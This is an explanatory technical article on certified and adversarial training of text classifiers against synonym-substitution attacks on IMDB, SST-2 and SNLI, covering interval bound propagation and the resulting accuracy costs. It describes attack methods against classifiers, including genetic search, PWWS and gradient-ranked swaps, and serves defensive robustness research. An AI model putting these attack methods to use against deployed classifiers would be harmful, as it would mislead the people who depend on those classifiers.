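# The accuracy cost of certified training against synonym substitution on IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI

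## How certified accuracy is measured and how a model is trained for it

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Neural networks do this well on ordinary text, but replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change their predictions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A normally trained network correctly classified the review as negative, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

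Certified training adjusts a network so that a computer can prove, text by text, that no permitted synonym swap changes a correct prediction. Networks trained this way make more mistakes on unmodified text than normally trained ones, and the proof succeeds for only some of the texts they classify correctly. Measuring either loss requires a fixed list of permitted swaps, because a network can be robust under one list but not another.

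### The datasets

Most of the measurements come from three English datasets. IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. All of them are strongly for or against the film. The reviews are long, averaging 229 words according to *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018).

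SST-2 has the same two labels, but its texts are single sentences, typically about twenty words long. It comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues collected 11,855 sentences from film reviews for the treebank and had people rate them. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The benchmark suite *GLUE* (2018) also includes SST-2.

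Unlike the sentiment tasks, SNLI gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In an example from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The test set has 10,000 pairs, but later papers report on 9,824 because about 2% never got a majority label from the annotators. Hypotheses average 8.3 words, and the standard attack may change only the hypothesis, so a certificate on SNLI covers about eight words, compared with a couple of hundred on IMDB. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy on SNLI and 50% on the sentiment tasks, so the same accuracy on SNLI and IMDB does not mean the model has done equally well.

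### Which swaps count

The usual substitution set goes back to Alzantot and colleagues, who needed synonyms for an attack. Ordinary word vectors such as GloVe are a poor source of synonyms because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. The nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", for example, include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) address this by adjusting the vectors after training. Their procedure pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart, with a penalty for changing the original neighbourhoods too much. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", though the last is not a synonym.

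Alzantot and colleagues take up to eight of a word's nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in this counter-fitted space, then use a language model to discard those that fit the surrounding text badly. Their attack makes one swap at a time and recomputes the neighbours after each, so a word can drift from its original meaning over several swaps. To make robustness to such swaps provable, Jia and colleagues compute every substitution set once, from the original text, and forbid repeated swaps. A substitute passes their language-model filter if it lowers the log-likelihood of the text, over a window of six words on either side, by no more than 5. Every word may change at the same time.

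Jia and colleagues apply the language-model filter only at test time and train the classifier against all the neighbours, so as not to tailor it to one particular language model. The classifier thus gives up accuracy for robustness to some swaps that no attacker in the test may make. Swaps may also change a review's meaning. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers agreed with the original label, but their attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review. The certified setting has no such cap. One altered review printed by Jia and colleagues changes "the worst movie I ever saw" to "the toughest movie I ever saw", and it is not obvious that a classifier should treat those alike.

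Giving all synonyms the same vector does not avoid the problem, because it also merges words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that, since neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary end up in a single class that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the remaining words have no neighbours. An attacker may not replace words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, so a model could be certified by relying on them alone. On IMDB the researchers delete such words before passing the text to the model.

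*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still use neighbour sets of this kind, defining synonyms as the nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance. The main exception among the early experiments is *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), which draws synonyms from a paraphrase database, keeps those with the right part of speech, and trains against at most three swaps per sentence. Its certified figures are for an easier problem than those of Jia and colleagues, so the two do not belong in one ranking.

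### Four accuracies

With at most three swaps, no SST test sentence has more than 5,136 variants, so a computer can try them all. Without a cap on swaps, trying every variant is impractical for most IMDB reviews. The median review has 10^31 variants, and the maximum is 10^271. A word with eight substitutes has nine possible forms, so about 33 such words are enough to give 10^31 combinations. A machine that classified a billion variants per second would need over 300 trillion years for the median review.

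Papers therefore report several accuracies, each a share of the test texts:

- *Clean accuracy* counts the texts that the model classifies correctly as they stand.
- *Attack accuracy* counts those on which the model is still correct for the worst variant that some search procedure finds.
- *Robust accuracy* counts those on which it is correct for every variant.
- *Certified accuracy* counts those for which a proof shows that it is correct for every variant.

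On the same set of texts, these always stand in the order

certified ≤ robust ≤ attack ≤ clean.

The first inequality holds because a sound proof cannot succeed for a text that has a failing variant. The second holds because a search can miss failing variants, but any it finds are real. The third holds because the unmodified text is one of its own variants, so a text the model already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack. The order can also be used to check software, because attack accuracy below certified accuracy would mean the certificates were wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, runs a strong attack at several strengths and confirms that attack accuracy stays above certified accuracy each time.

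Searches sometimes miss variants that change the prediction. Huang and colleagues allow up to three keyboard typos in the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", which gives 2,951 variants. Their search found none that changed the prediction, but trying all of them showed that replacing "seen" with "sern" did. The sentence therefore counts towards attack accuracy but not robust accuracy.

A proof attempt can also fail on a text where the model is robust, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains. A *complete* verifier fails only when a failing variant exists, but complete verification is NP-complete and does not scale to networks of common size. An *incomplete* verifier is fast but computes only a bound on how bad the worst case could be. When it fails, either the model is not robust on that text or the bound was too loose to show that it is. Most certified accuracies for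 text come from incomplete verifiers.

Computing time also determines sample size. For one IMDB model, Jia and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute certificates for 1,000 reviews and over three hours to attack the same reviews with their genetic search, which recombines altered texts. They therefore report robustness on 1,000 random test reviews instead of all 25,000. At an accuracy near 75%, the standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.4 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

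### Three differences that are easy to confuse

"The accuracy cost of certification" can mean any of three differences in accuracy. For example, the best IMDB model of Jia and colleagues, a small convolutional network, had 89% clean accuracy after normal training. After certified training, it had 81% clean accuracy, 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy.

The *clean cost* is how much less accurate a model with certified training is on unmodified text than a normally trained model of the same architecture. Here it is 8 points.

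The certified model's certified accuracy is about 7 points below its clean accuracy because it classifies some texts correctly but without a guarantee. Adding this drop to the clean accuracy lost through certified training gives the full gap between 89% and 74.2%, which combines ordinary mistakes with correct predictions without a guarantee.

The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is 0.8 points, and robust accuracy on these reviews must lie within it. A perfect verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy of this trained network by at most 0.8 points. About 6 of the 7 points between the model's clean and certified accuracy come from reviews for which the search found an actual failing variant. Loose bounds could still have lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 points overall if they pushed the network towards a worse fit during training. That effect would appear as lower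 clean accuracy, which the gap at test time doesn't measure.

### Interval bound propagation

The proofs mainly use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes, without running the network on each variant. No variant can produce a value outside these limits. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made IBP work as a training method for image classifiers, and the two 2019 papers extended it to text.

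As a toy example, suppose a text consists of one word with the vector (1, 0), and that word has one permitted substitute with the vector (0, 1). The model adds the two coordinates to get a score and predicts "positive", the correct label, if the score exceeds 0.5.

The calculation begins with a box around the word vectors. For each coordinate, the lower limit is the smallest value that any permitted word has there, and the upper limit is the largest. In the toy case both coordinates run from 0 to 1, so the box is the unit square. A longer text gets one box per word position. (Huang and colleagues start from a tighter shape that makes use of their cap on the number of swaps, and switch to boxes after the first layer.)

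Next come the affine layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a constant vector b. Here it is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ, halfway between the limits, and its radius r, half the distance between them. Then

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The signs drop out because the worst case can take each input at whichever end of its range pushes the output furthest. In the toy case W is (1, 1) and b is 0. The centre of the box is (0.5, 0.5) and so is its radius, so the score has centre 1 and radius 1. Its range is 0 to 2.

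Between affine layers, a network applies activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh. These functions never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to the lower and upper limits of the input gives the limits of the output. Jia and colleagues derived further rules for the multiplications in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and for attention.

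In the toy case, the true score is 1 for both words, since 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 are equal. This is well above the threshold of 0.5, so the model is right for both. But the computed lower limit is 0, which is below the threshold, so the certificate fails. On a test set containing only this text, clean, attack and robust accuracy would all be 100%, and certified accuracy would be 0%.

The affine rule gives the exact minimum and maximum of the sum over the square, 0 and 2. These bounds are loose for the actual words because the square includes the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), where there is no word. The first coordinate of a word is low only when the second is high, but a box lets the two vary independently. A box in 300 dimensions, the length of the GloVe vectors that Jia and colleagues start from, has 2^300 corners and contains at most nine permitted words. Transforming the word vectors with a learned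 layer before drawing the box can reduce this problem considerably. The problem recurs at each later layer because the method treats that layer's outputs as free to vary independently, and Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

With more than two classes, the network produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each class. In the worst case, the correct class's logit is at its lower limit and every other logit is at its upper limit. If the correct class still has the highest logit, no variant can change the prediction.

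Comparing the limits of the two scores can also be needlessly pessimistic. If a hidden value h ranges from 0 to 1, and the correct class scores h + 0.5 while a rival class scores h, the correct class always scores 0.5 higher. But its lower limit of 0.5 is below the rival's upper limit of 1, so the comparison fails to certify the prediction. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by folding the last affine layer into the comparison and bounding the difference between the two scores directly. The certificate then succeeds because h cancels in the difference. The procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

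### Training for the certificate

Applied to a normally trained network, IBP usually yields limits too wide to prove anything. Certified training therefore puts the limits into the training objective. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × normal loss + κ × worst-case loss

summed over the training texts, with κ between 0 and 1. The normal loss is the usual cross-entropy on the unmodified text, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The worst-case loss is the same formula applied to the worst-case logits. Cross-entropy grows when a rival's logit rises or the correct one falls, so no variant can have a loss above this value. Adversarial training errs in the opposite direction, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out: it minimises the loss on the worst variant that a search has found,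 and the true worst case may be higher.

Jia and colleagues use κ = 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. (Gowal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues attach κ to the normal loss instead, so their 0.25 corresponds to 0.75 here.)

Training can lower the worst-case loss by reducing the number of variants the model actually gets wrong, or by changing the weights so that the computed limits are closer to the true values. Gowal and colleagues measured the second effect in IBP-trained image networks by comparing the error rate that IBP could guarantee with the one from an exact solver, which needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10, IBP gave 68.44% and the solver 67.96% for the larger of two permitted pixel changes. For the smaller change, IBP gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%, so a gap of about six points can remain after training.

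Training on the full box from the start tends to go badly, and the usual remedy is to widen the box gradually, which gives the optimiser an easier problem to begin with. A factor ε scales each box towards the original word's vector and rises from 0 to 1 over the first part of training. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, this part takes 20 to 50 passes through the data. In the toy case, with (1, 0) as the original word, the first coordinate runs from 1 − ε to 1 and the second from 0 to ε. The score then ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the model passes its threshold test as long as ε is below 0.5. The substitute lies outside the box until ε reaches 1, so the smaller boxes guarantee nothing about it.

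How much the schedule matters is less clear than it first appears. Jia and colleagues normally raise κ along with ε, and they measured certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews with one or both held at their final values:

| Network | Both rise | Only ε fixed | Only κ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| Convolutional | 72.5 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
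| LSTM | 62.5 | 43.7 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

When training uses the full box from the start while κ rises, the bag-of-words model, which averages its word vectors, loses 22 points and the LSTM loses 19. Fixing κ as well removes most of that loss for these two networks, though not for the convolutional one. Widening the box gradually is a sensible default, but the large losses come from combining a full box at the start with a rising κ.

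The choice of κ sets the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, so a reported drop in clean accuracy always belongs to one value of κ and one round of tuning. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods, many of which now combine the worst-case loss with an adversarial one. Kaulen and colleagues systematically searched the settings of such methods on image benchmarks and traced the whole trade-off between the two accuracies. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both. Experiments on text have had no comparable search, so the published drops in clean accuracy may well be larger than the method requires.

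## The first certified models on IMDB movie reviews

The network whose clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% was the best of three that Jia and colleagues trained on IMDB. All three start from GloVe vectors, pass each one through a learned layer, and at some point average over the whole review. The bag-of-words model averages the transformed word vectors and feeds the result to a small two-layer network. The convolutional network (CNN) combines each word with the words beside it before averaging. The LSTM processes the review in both directions and updates a running memory at every word.

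Jia and colleagues trained each network separately with normal training, certified training and *data augmentation*, which adds four randomly altered copies of every review to the training set and then trains as usual. They left out adversarial training because a search at every training step would have been too slow. All three methods used the same learning rate, dropout and weight decay.

For the attack, a genetic search keeps 60 altered versions of a review and improves them over 40 rounds. In each round it recombines versions, favouring those that bring the network closest to a mistake, and makes further swaps. The results on 1,000 random test reviews were as follows:

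| Training | Network | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Normal | CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Normal | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | Bag of words | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Data augmentation | CNN | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Bag of words | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Certified | CNN | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

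These figures come from the published conference paper. Its abstract rounds the CNN's results to 8% for normal training and 35% for data augmentation, but the ACL Anthology's catalogue entry gives 12% and 41%.

Under attack, the normally trained networks get fewer than one review in ten right. Data augmentation raises this only to about a third, since four random copies cover almost none of a review's variants (the median is 10^31). The augmented networks have near-zero certified accuracy, but this may greatly understate their robustness, because IBP bounds are very wide for a network that has not trained against them. The augmented CNN's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% (certified) to 35.2% (under attack). After certified training, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are within two points of each other for every network.

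### Which reviews still fail

Jia and colleagues also examined development reviews that the CNN classified correctly before the search altered them and incorrectly afterward. After normal training, the network had given the correct label more than 70% probability on 92% of these reviews in their original form. The share was 87% after data augmentation and 14% after certified training, so the certified network was already unsure about most of the reviews it misclassified under attack. In the ten examples printed for this network, its confidence on the original review ranges from 50.1% to 72.5%.

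The search sometimes caused an error in the normally trained network with only a couple of swaps, but it often made many more. In one review it changed 15 words, for example turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Certified training nearly eliminated errors that took many swaps, so when the search still succeeded, it almost always made only a couple.

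A likely reason is that the worst-case loss covers every word's range at once. In a network that averages over 200 words, many small shifts in the same direction add up to a large one, so training has to shrink the effect of nearly every swap. The remaining failures are reviews so close to the decision boundary that swapping one or two words can change the prediction.

### How the loss depends on the training weight

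To see how the 8-point clean cost depends on κ, the weight on the worst-case loss, Jia and colleagues trained CNNs with final values of κ between 0.01 and 1, and others with between 1 and 64 augmented copies of each review. They plotted clean accuracy against attack accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. (Certified accuracy would have been unfair to the augmented networks, whose IBP bounds are so wide.)

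Adding more augmented copies made the CNN only somewhat more robust. Certified training gave much higher accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy. The network in the table was trained with κ = 0.8 until certified accuracy on the development set was highest, with no safeguard for clean accuracy. A lower κ would probably reduce clean accuracy by fewer than 8 points, but the model would be less robust.

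Using the same training settings throughout also makes the 8-point clean cost less certain. If those settings suit certified training better, a separately tuned normal CNN would score above 89% and the cost would be larger, while if they suit normal training better, the cost would be smaller. Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy on IMDB only for the CNN, so the clean cost for the other two networks is unknown. On SNLI, where an attacker can change only about eight words, their bag-of-words model lost 4 points.

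The extra computation is modest. One pass through the data takes two to four times as long with certified training as with normal training.

### Why a small gap at test time can hide a large cost

At test time, loose bounds account for at most 0.8 of the roughly 15 points between the normal CNN's clean accuracy and the certified CNN's certified accuracy. But that figure comes from a network that training has already adapted to these bounds. Certified training steers the network away from functions that are accurate but hard to bound, and the resulting loss appears as lower clean accuracy.

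The LSTM illustrates this. Jia and colleagues suspect that its bounds are loose because it computes a step for every word, and looseness can grow with each step. Its certified accuracy is only 1.7 points below its attack accuracy, and both are more than ten points below the CNN's. If loose bounds mattered only at test time, attack accuracy would be high and certified accuracy much lower. The architecture suits the task well enough, since Alzantot and colleagues got 90% clean accuracy from a normally trained LSTM on IMDB. Loose bounds during training would explain these results, but harder optimisation could too.

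Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out what makes interval bounds tight and what this does to a network. They define *tightness* as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two affine layers with weights W₁ and W₂, and inputs that can each move by ε, the two radii are

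smallest box: |W₂W₁| ε

IBP box: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a list with the same number in every place. The smallest box allows positive and negative effects to cancel before the minus signs disappear. IBP removes the minus signs first.

Suppose an input x can change by up to 1 in either direction, two hidden values both equal x, and the output is the first hidden value minus half the second. The output is then x/2, so it can change by up to 0.5. IBP treats the hidden values as independent and gives a bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the tightness is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

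IBP is exact for such a network only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Each input can then move each output in only one direction, which makes it harder to represent effects that depend on context, such as negation. The restriction is severe in a wide network. If two layers connect 100 inputs to 100 outputs and no weight is zero, only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. The restriction is milder for the last layers of the IMDB networks because these networks have a single final output.

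Image experiments by Mao and colleagues show how much this can reduce accuracy. They compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using one small architecture, and certified the trained networks with a more precise verifier than IBP. With the smaller of two limits on pixel changes, IBP training produced a tightness of 0.80, with 63.0% clean and 51.3% certified accuracy. SABR, which propagates only a small part of each box during training, produced a tightness of 0.18, with 75.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy. Allowing looser bounds thus raised clean accuracy by 12.6 points and certified accuracy by 6.4 points.

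For the larger pixel change, the two methods had almost the same certified accuracy, 31.0% and 31.2%, but SABR's clean accuracy was still 6 points higher. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training on images, also found that the effect depends on the size of the change. For small changes, the best certified networks had a tightness close to zero. For larger changes, networks of similar tightness could differ widely in certified accuracy.

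It is not clear whether synonym swaps are more like the small image changes or the larger ones. Every word in a review may change at once, and some permitted swaps are far from subtle, which suggests they are more like the larger ones. The image results therefore make it plausible that loose bounds cause a substantial part of the CNN's 8-point loss in clean accuracy on IMDB, but they can't show how many of those points.

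### Why the certified network does not fit its training data

The certified CNN classifies only 86% of its training reviews correctly, even without word swaps. The normally trained CNN does better on reviews it has never seen. This suggests that the certified network loses accuracy mainly because it fails to learn many of its training reviews, not because it memorises them and generalises badly. Jia and colleagues made the network deeper and then wider, but it still underfit.

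They suggest that the swaps may add a lot of noise to the training data, but find this explanation unsatisfying because a large enough network should still be able to memorise the reviews. This objection has some merit, because swaps never change the length of a review. Two reviews of different lengths therefore can't turn into each other, and long reviews of the same length almost never will, so a flexible enough network could fit every review and all its variants.

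Training might not find such a network. With κ at 0.8, the loss on unmodified reviews gets only a fifth of the weight. Training also stopped when certified accuracy on the development set was best, rather than when the network had learned as much as it could. The 86% is partly a result of these choices.

Jia and colleagues say that better optimisation might help, and their schedule experiment supports this. The CNN's certified accuracy varied by about 9 points across the four schedules they tried, even though the network, data and final objective were the same each time. The optimiser therefore does not reliably find the best solution available.

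Further evidence came from an artificial task in which an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, but only with 50 passes of normal training before the worst-case loss was introduced. Without those passes, it got stuck in poor solutions. On IMDB, by contrast, κ and the size of the boxes rise from the start of training.

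Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on images. Their search found better trade-offs for plain IBP when training spent longer on the normal loss, and moving gradually from the normal to the worst-case loss proved crucial. This may be compatible with the IMDB experiment, in which the CNN did slightly better with κ at its final value throughout. Jia and colleagues compared only certified accuracy in that experiment, and the difference was 2 points on 1,000 reviews, while Kaulen and colleagues looked for settings that did well on both clean and certified accuracy. A gradual change in κ could improve clean accuracy on IMDB, and the figures that Jia and colleagues report would not show it.

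Loose bounds, their remaining suggestion, best explain why a larger network did not help. Extra layers normally make the training data easier to fit, but IBP can lose precision at each one. When Mao and colleagues trained image networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training data peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening the networks helped, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.93% to 68.06%, and certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18%, for the smaller pixel change. These findings fit the IMDB result and count against the idea that the CNN is too small. They don't distinguish loose bounds from poor optimisation, since tighter bounds and a better schedule could each improve the fit.

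### The cost of imperfect synonyms

Some of the loss would remain even with exact bounds and perfect optimisation, because the permitted swaps are not all synonyms. For example, a model might give each word a score and label a review negative if the total is below zero. If "worst" scores −2, "toughest" scores −0.5, and the rest of a negative review adds up to +1, replacing "worst" with "toughest" raises the total from −1 to +0.5, and the model mislabels the review.

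Interval bounds are exact here because each word contributes a single number and the attacker can choose each word independently, so adding up the highest permitted scores gives the true worst case. To make the model robust on this review without changing the other words' scores, training has to lower the score of "toughest" below −1. The model may then misread praise such as "her toughest role yet". It could instead learn to rely more on the other words and less on "worst", but this discards good evidence that a film is bad. Both changes remove something that was useful on ordinary text, and a better verifier would not prevent this loss.

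The swap from "worst" to "toughest" occurs in three of the ten altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print for the normally trained CNN. In another, "badly written" becomes "desperately written". Their certified CNN also fails on some doubtful swaps. In a review that complains about a film's monsters, the search changes "silliest" to "weirdest", though calling a monster weird is hardly a criticism. In another, which calls a film "garbage", the word becomes "refuse". The noun "refuse" is a synonym, but "refuse" is also a common verb, and GloVe has one vector for both.

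Other failures come from the network itself. In a positive review, replacing "hideous" with "ghastly" changed the prediction, though the two words mean nearly the same thing. The printed examples show that both kinds of error occur, but ten reviews are too few to estimate the proportion of each.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked counter-fitted neighbours against the dictionary database WordNet. They took words that an attack had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense the word had in its sentence. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were neither.

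Jia and colleagues allow at most eight neighbours and limit their distance, so their lists should be better. But even if the nearest eight included all the synonyms and related forms, they would fill fewer than three of those places on average. WordNet is a strict test, however, because swapping in a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still leave a reviewer's verdict unchanged.

People also doubt that such swaps preserve meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers short passages before and after a swap and asked whether the meaning was the same. For an attack that chooses from 50 counter-fitted neighbours, only 24% of the swaps scored above "somewhat agree" on average. A successful attack usually needs several swaps, all of which have to be acceptable. Hauser and colleagues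 therefore estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied, from four different methods, did not preserve meaning. These attacks draw on larger or looser lists than the one used for certification on IMDB, so the estimate cannot be applied to that list.

For a sentiment classifier, whether the review is still positive or negative matters more than whether its exact meaning survives, and the results on this are more favourable. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues changed only 14.7% of the words on average, and volunteers nearly always still gave the original label. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators judge the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the altered texts that the paper's search had constructed as vulnerable.

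Even these figures imply a limit on how robust a classifier should be. If a swap really turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that keeps the old label counts as robust but is wrong about the new text. The limit could be lower than the figures suggest, because the searches chose swaps that would mislead a network rather than a person. Neither study searched the full substitution sets for variants that change a human reader's verdict, so it is unknown how much of the CNN's lost accuracy even an ideal certified classifier would have to lose.

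## Adversarially trained models on IMDB

Adversarial training uses harmful swaps but no bounds, so it gives some indication of how much the swaps themselves reduce accuracy. If an adversarially trained CNN withstands the same swaps and loses less than 8 points of clean accuracy, part of the certified CNN's drop in accuracy probably comes from the certification method. Jia and colleagues could not make this comparison because the search for harmful swaps was too slow. Later methods speed up the search with gradients, which measure how the loss changes as a word vector moves.

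### Searching between the words

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). It searches the *convex hull* of each substitution set, which is the smallest convex region containing the vectors of the original word and its substitutes. Every point in the hull is a weighted average

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

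where v₁ to v_T are the permitted vectors, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the earlier toy example, the permitted vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hull is the straight line between them. The score adds the two coordinates and is 1 everywhere on that line. Over the square that IBP uses, it ranges from 0 to 2.

At each training step, ASCC takes ten gradient steps to find weights that push the network's prediction far from its prediction on the original text. It then minimises the normal loss plus four times the difference between the two predictions.

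Most points in the hull are mixtures that match no real word, so the search includes a penalty that favours putting nearly all the weight on one word. For a CNN on IMDB, this penalty raised clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%, and accuracy under PWWS, an attack that swaps the most influential words first, from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training against inputs that match no real word thus seems to lower accuracy even without certification, which supports the suspicion that the parts of IBP's boxes containing no real words do the same.

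The hull lies inside the box, so the losses stand in this order:

worst loss over permitted texts ≤ worst loss over the hulls ≤ IBP's limit on the loss

ASCC searches the convex hull of the synonyms' word vectors for the point with the highest loss, but it may miss that point. The loss it finds can therefore be above or below the worst loss over permitted texts, so a low value doesn't prove that the loss is low on every permitted text.

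ASCC also trains the word vectors, and its gradients update the vectors of all the substitutes at once. Much of the robustness ends up in these vectors. When Dong and colleagues froze them and trained an LSTM on them normally, it had 84.1% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. With frozen GloVe vectors, the figures were 88.5% and 7.9%.

### Choosing real swaps by gradient

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, kept the search to real words. Their attack estimates how much a swap would raise the loss J from the approximation

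J(after swap) − J(before swap) ≈ (new vector − old vector) · gradient of J

If the gradient at a word is (2, −1), a substitute that shifts the word's vector by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and one that shifts it by (0.1, −0.2) scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the attack chooses the first. It finds the best substitute for every word, makes the swap with the highest score, and repeats until the prediction changes. It can change at most 25% of the words.

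The attack scores every possible swap with a single gradient calculation, which makes it about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack that Wang and colleagues tested. But the scores are estimates that are accurate only for small shifts, and they can rank swaps wrongly when the loss changes nonlinearly between two words.

ATFL, the training method built on this attack, gives equal weight to the losses on the original and attacked texts, and adds half the distance between the two texts' logits. Wang and colleagues tested it on news and topic classification, and its IMDB figures come from a later comparison.

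### Penalising the network's derivatives

Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input moves. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* calls its version the growth bound matrix (GBM). The entry M_ij is an upper limit, over all inputs, on the size of the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j. If swaps turn x into x′ and shift coordinate j by δ_j, then

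|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Training minimises a weighted sum of the normal loss and all the entries of M. On IMDB, this reduced the sum of M's entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for a CNN and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes text in both directions.

The inequality is sound, but it can be looser than IBP. In the toy example, both derivatives are 1 and the swap shifts each coordinate by 1, so the score may change by up to 2 in either direction. That gives a range of −1 to 3, twice as wide as IBP's range of 0 to 2, because GBM allows a coordinate to move either way from the original word even when all the substitutes lie on one side.

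The GBM bound is much looser for the CNN. Each filter slides over windows of three to five words, and the network keeps only its strongest response. That maximum can change by no more than the largest change in any single window, but the GBM inequality adds up contributions from every word in the review. If all 229 words of an average review can shift equally far, the GBM bound is at least 229/5, or about 46, times as wide as one based on windows. IBP avoids this problem by bounding each window separately and then taking the maximum.

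For the BiLSTM, the matrix covers only the last step in each direction and treats the network's memory up to that point as another input. Bounding the effect of swapping an earlier word would require carrying the bounds through every step in between, where Jia and colleagues suspect that LSTM bounds become loose.

The successor method, from *S-GBT*, also penalises second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. With T_ijk as an upper limit on the second derivative of output i with respect to coordinates j and k, its inequality is

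|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Because the new term can never be negative, the S-GBT limit for any given network is at least as wide as the GBM limit, despite the abstract's claim of tighter certified robustness.

A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the derivative at the original text. The proof starts from that derivative but then replaces it with M, the upper bound on the derivative over all texts. Suppose the function is x² and the original input is 0 and can move by up to 1, so the output changes by at most 1. The derivative is 2x, which reaches 2, so GBM gives a bound of 2. The second derivative is always 2, so S-GBT gives 2 + ½ × 2 = 3. Using the derivative at the original input, which is 0, would give 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, which is exact.

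Penalising both derivatives may still make a network smoother and harder to attack, which only an experiment can show.

### Clean cost and attack accuracy side by side

The GBM and S-GBT papers both reprint most of their comparison from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022). Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all 25,000 test reviews and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ones with PWWS, the genetic search and PSO, which, like the genetic search, evolves a population of altered texts.

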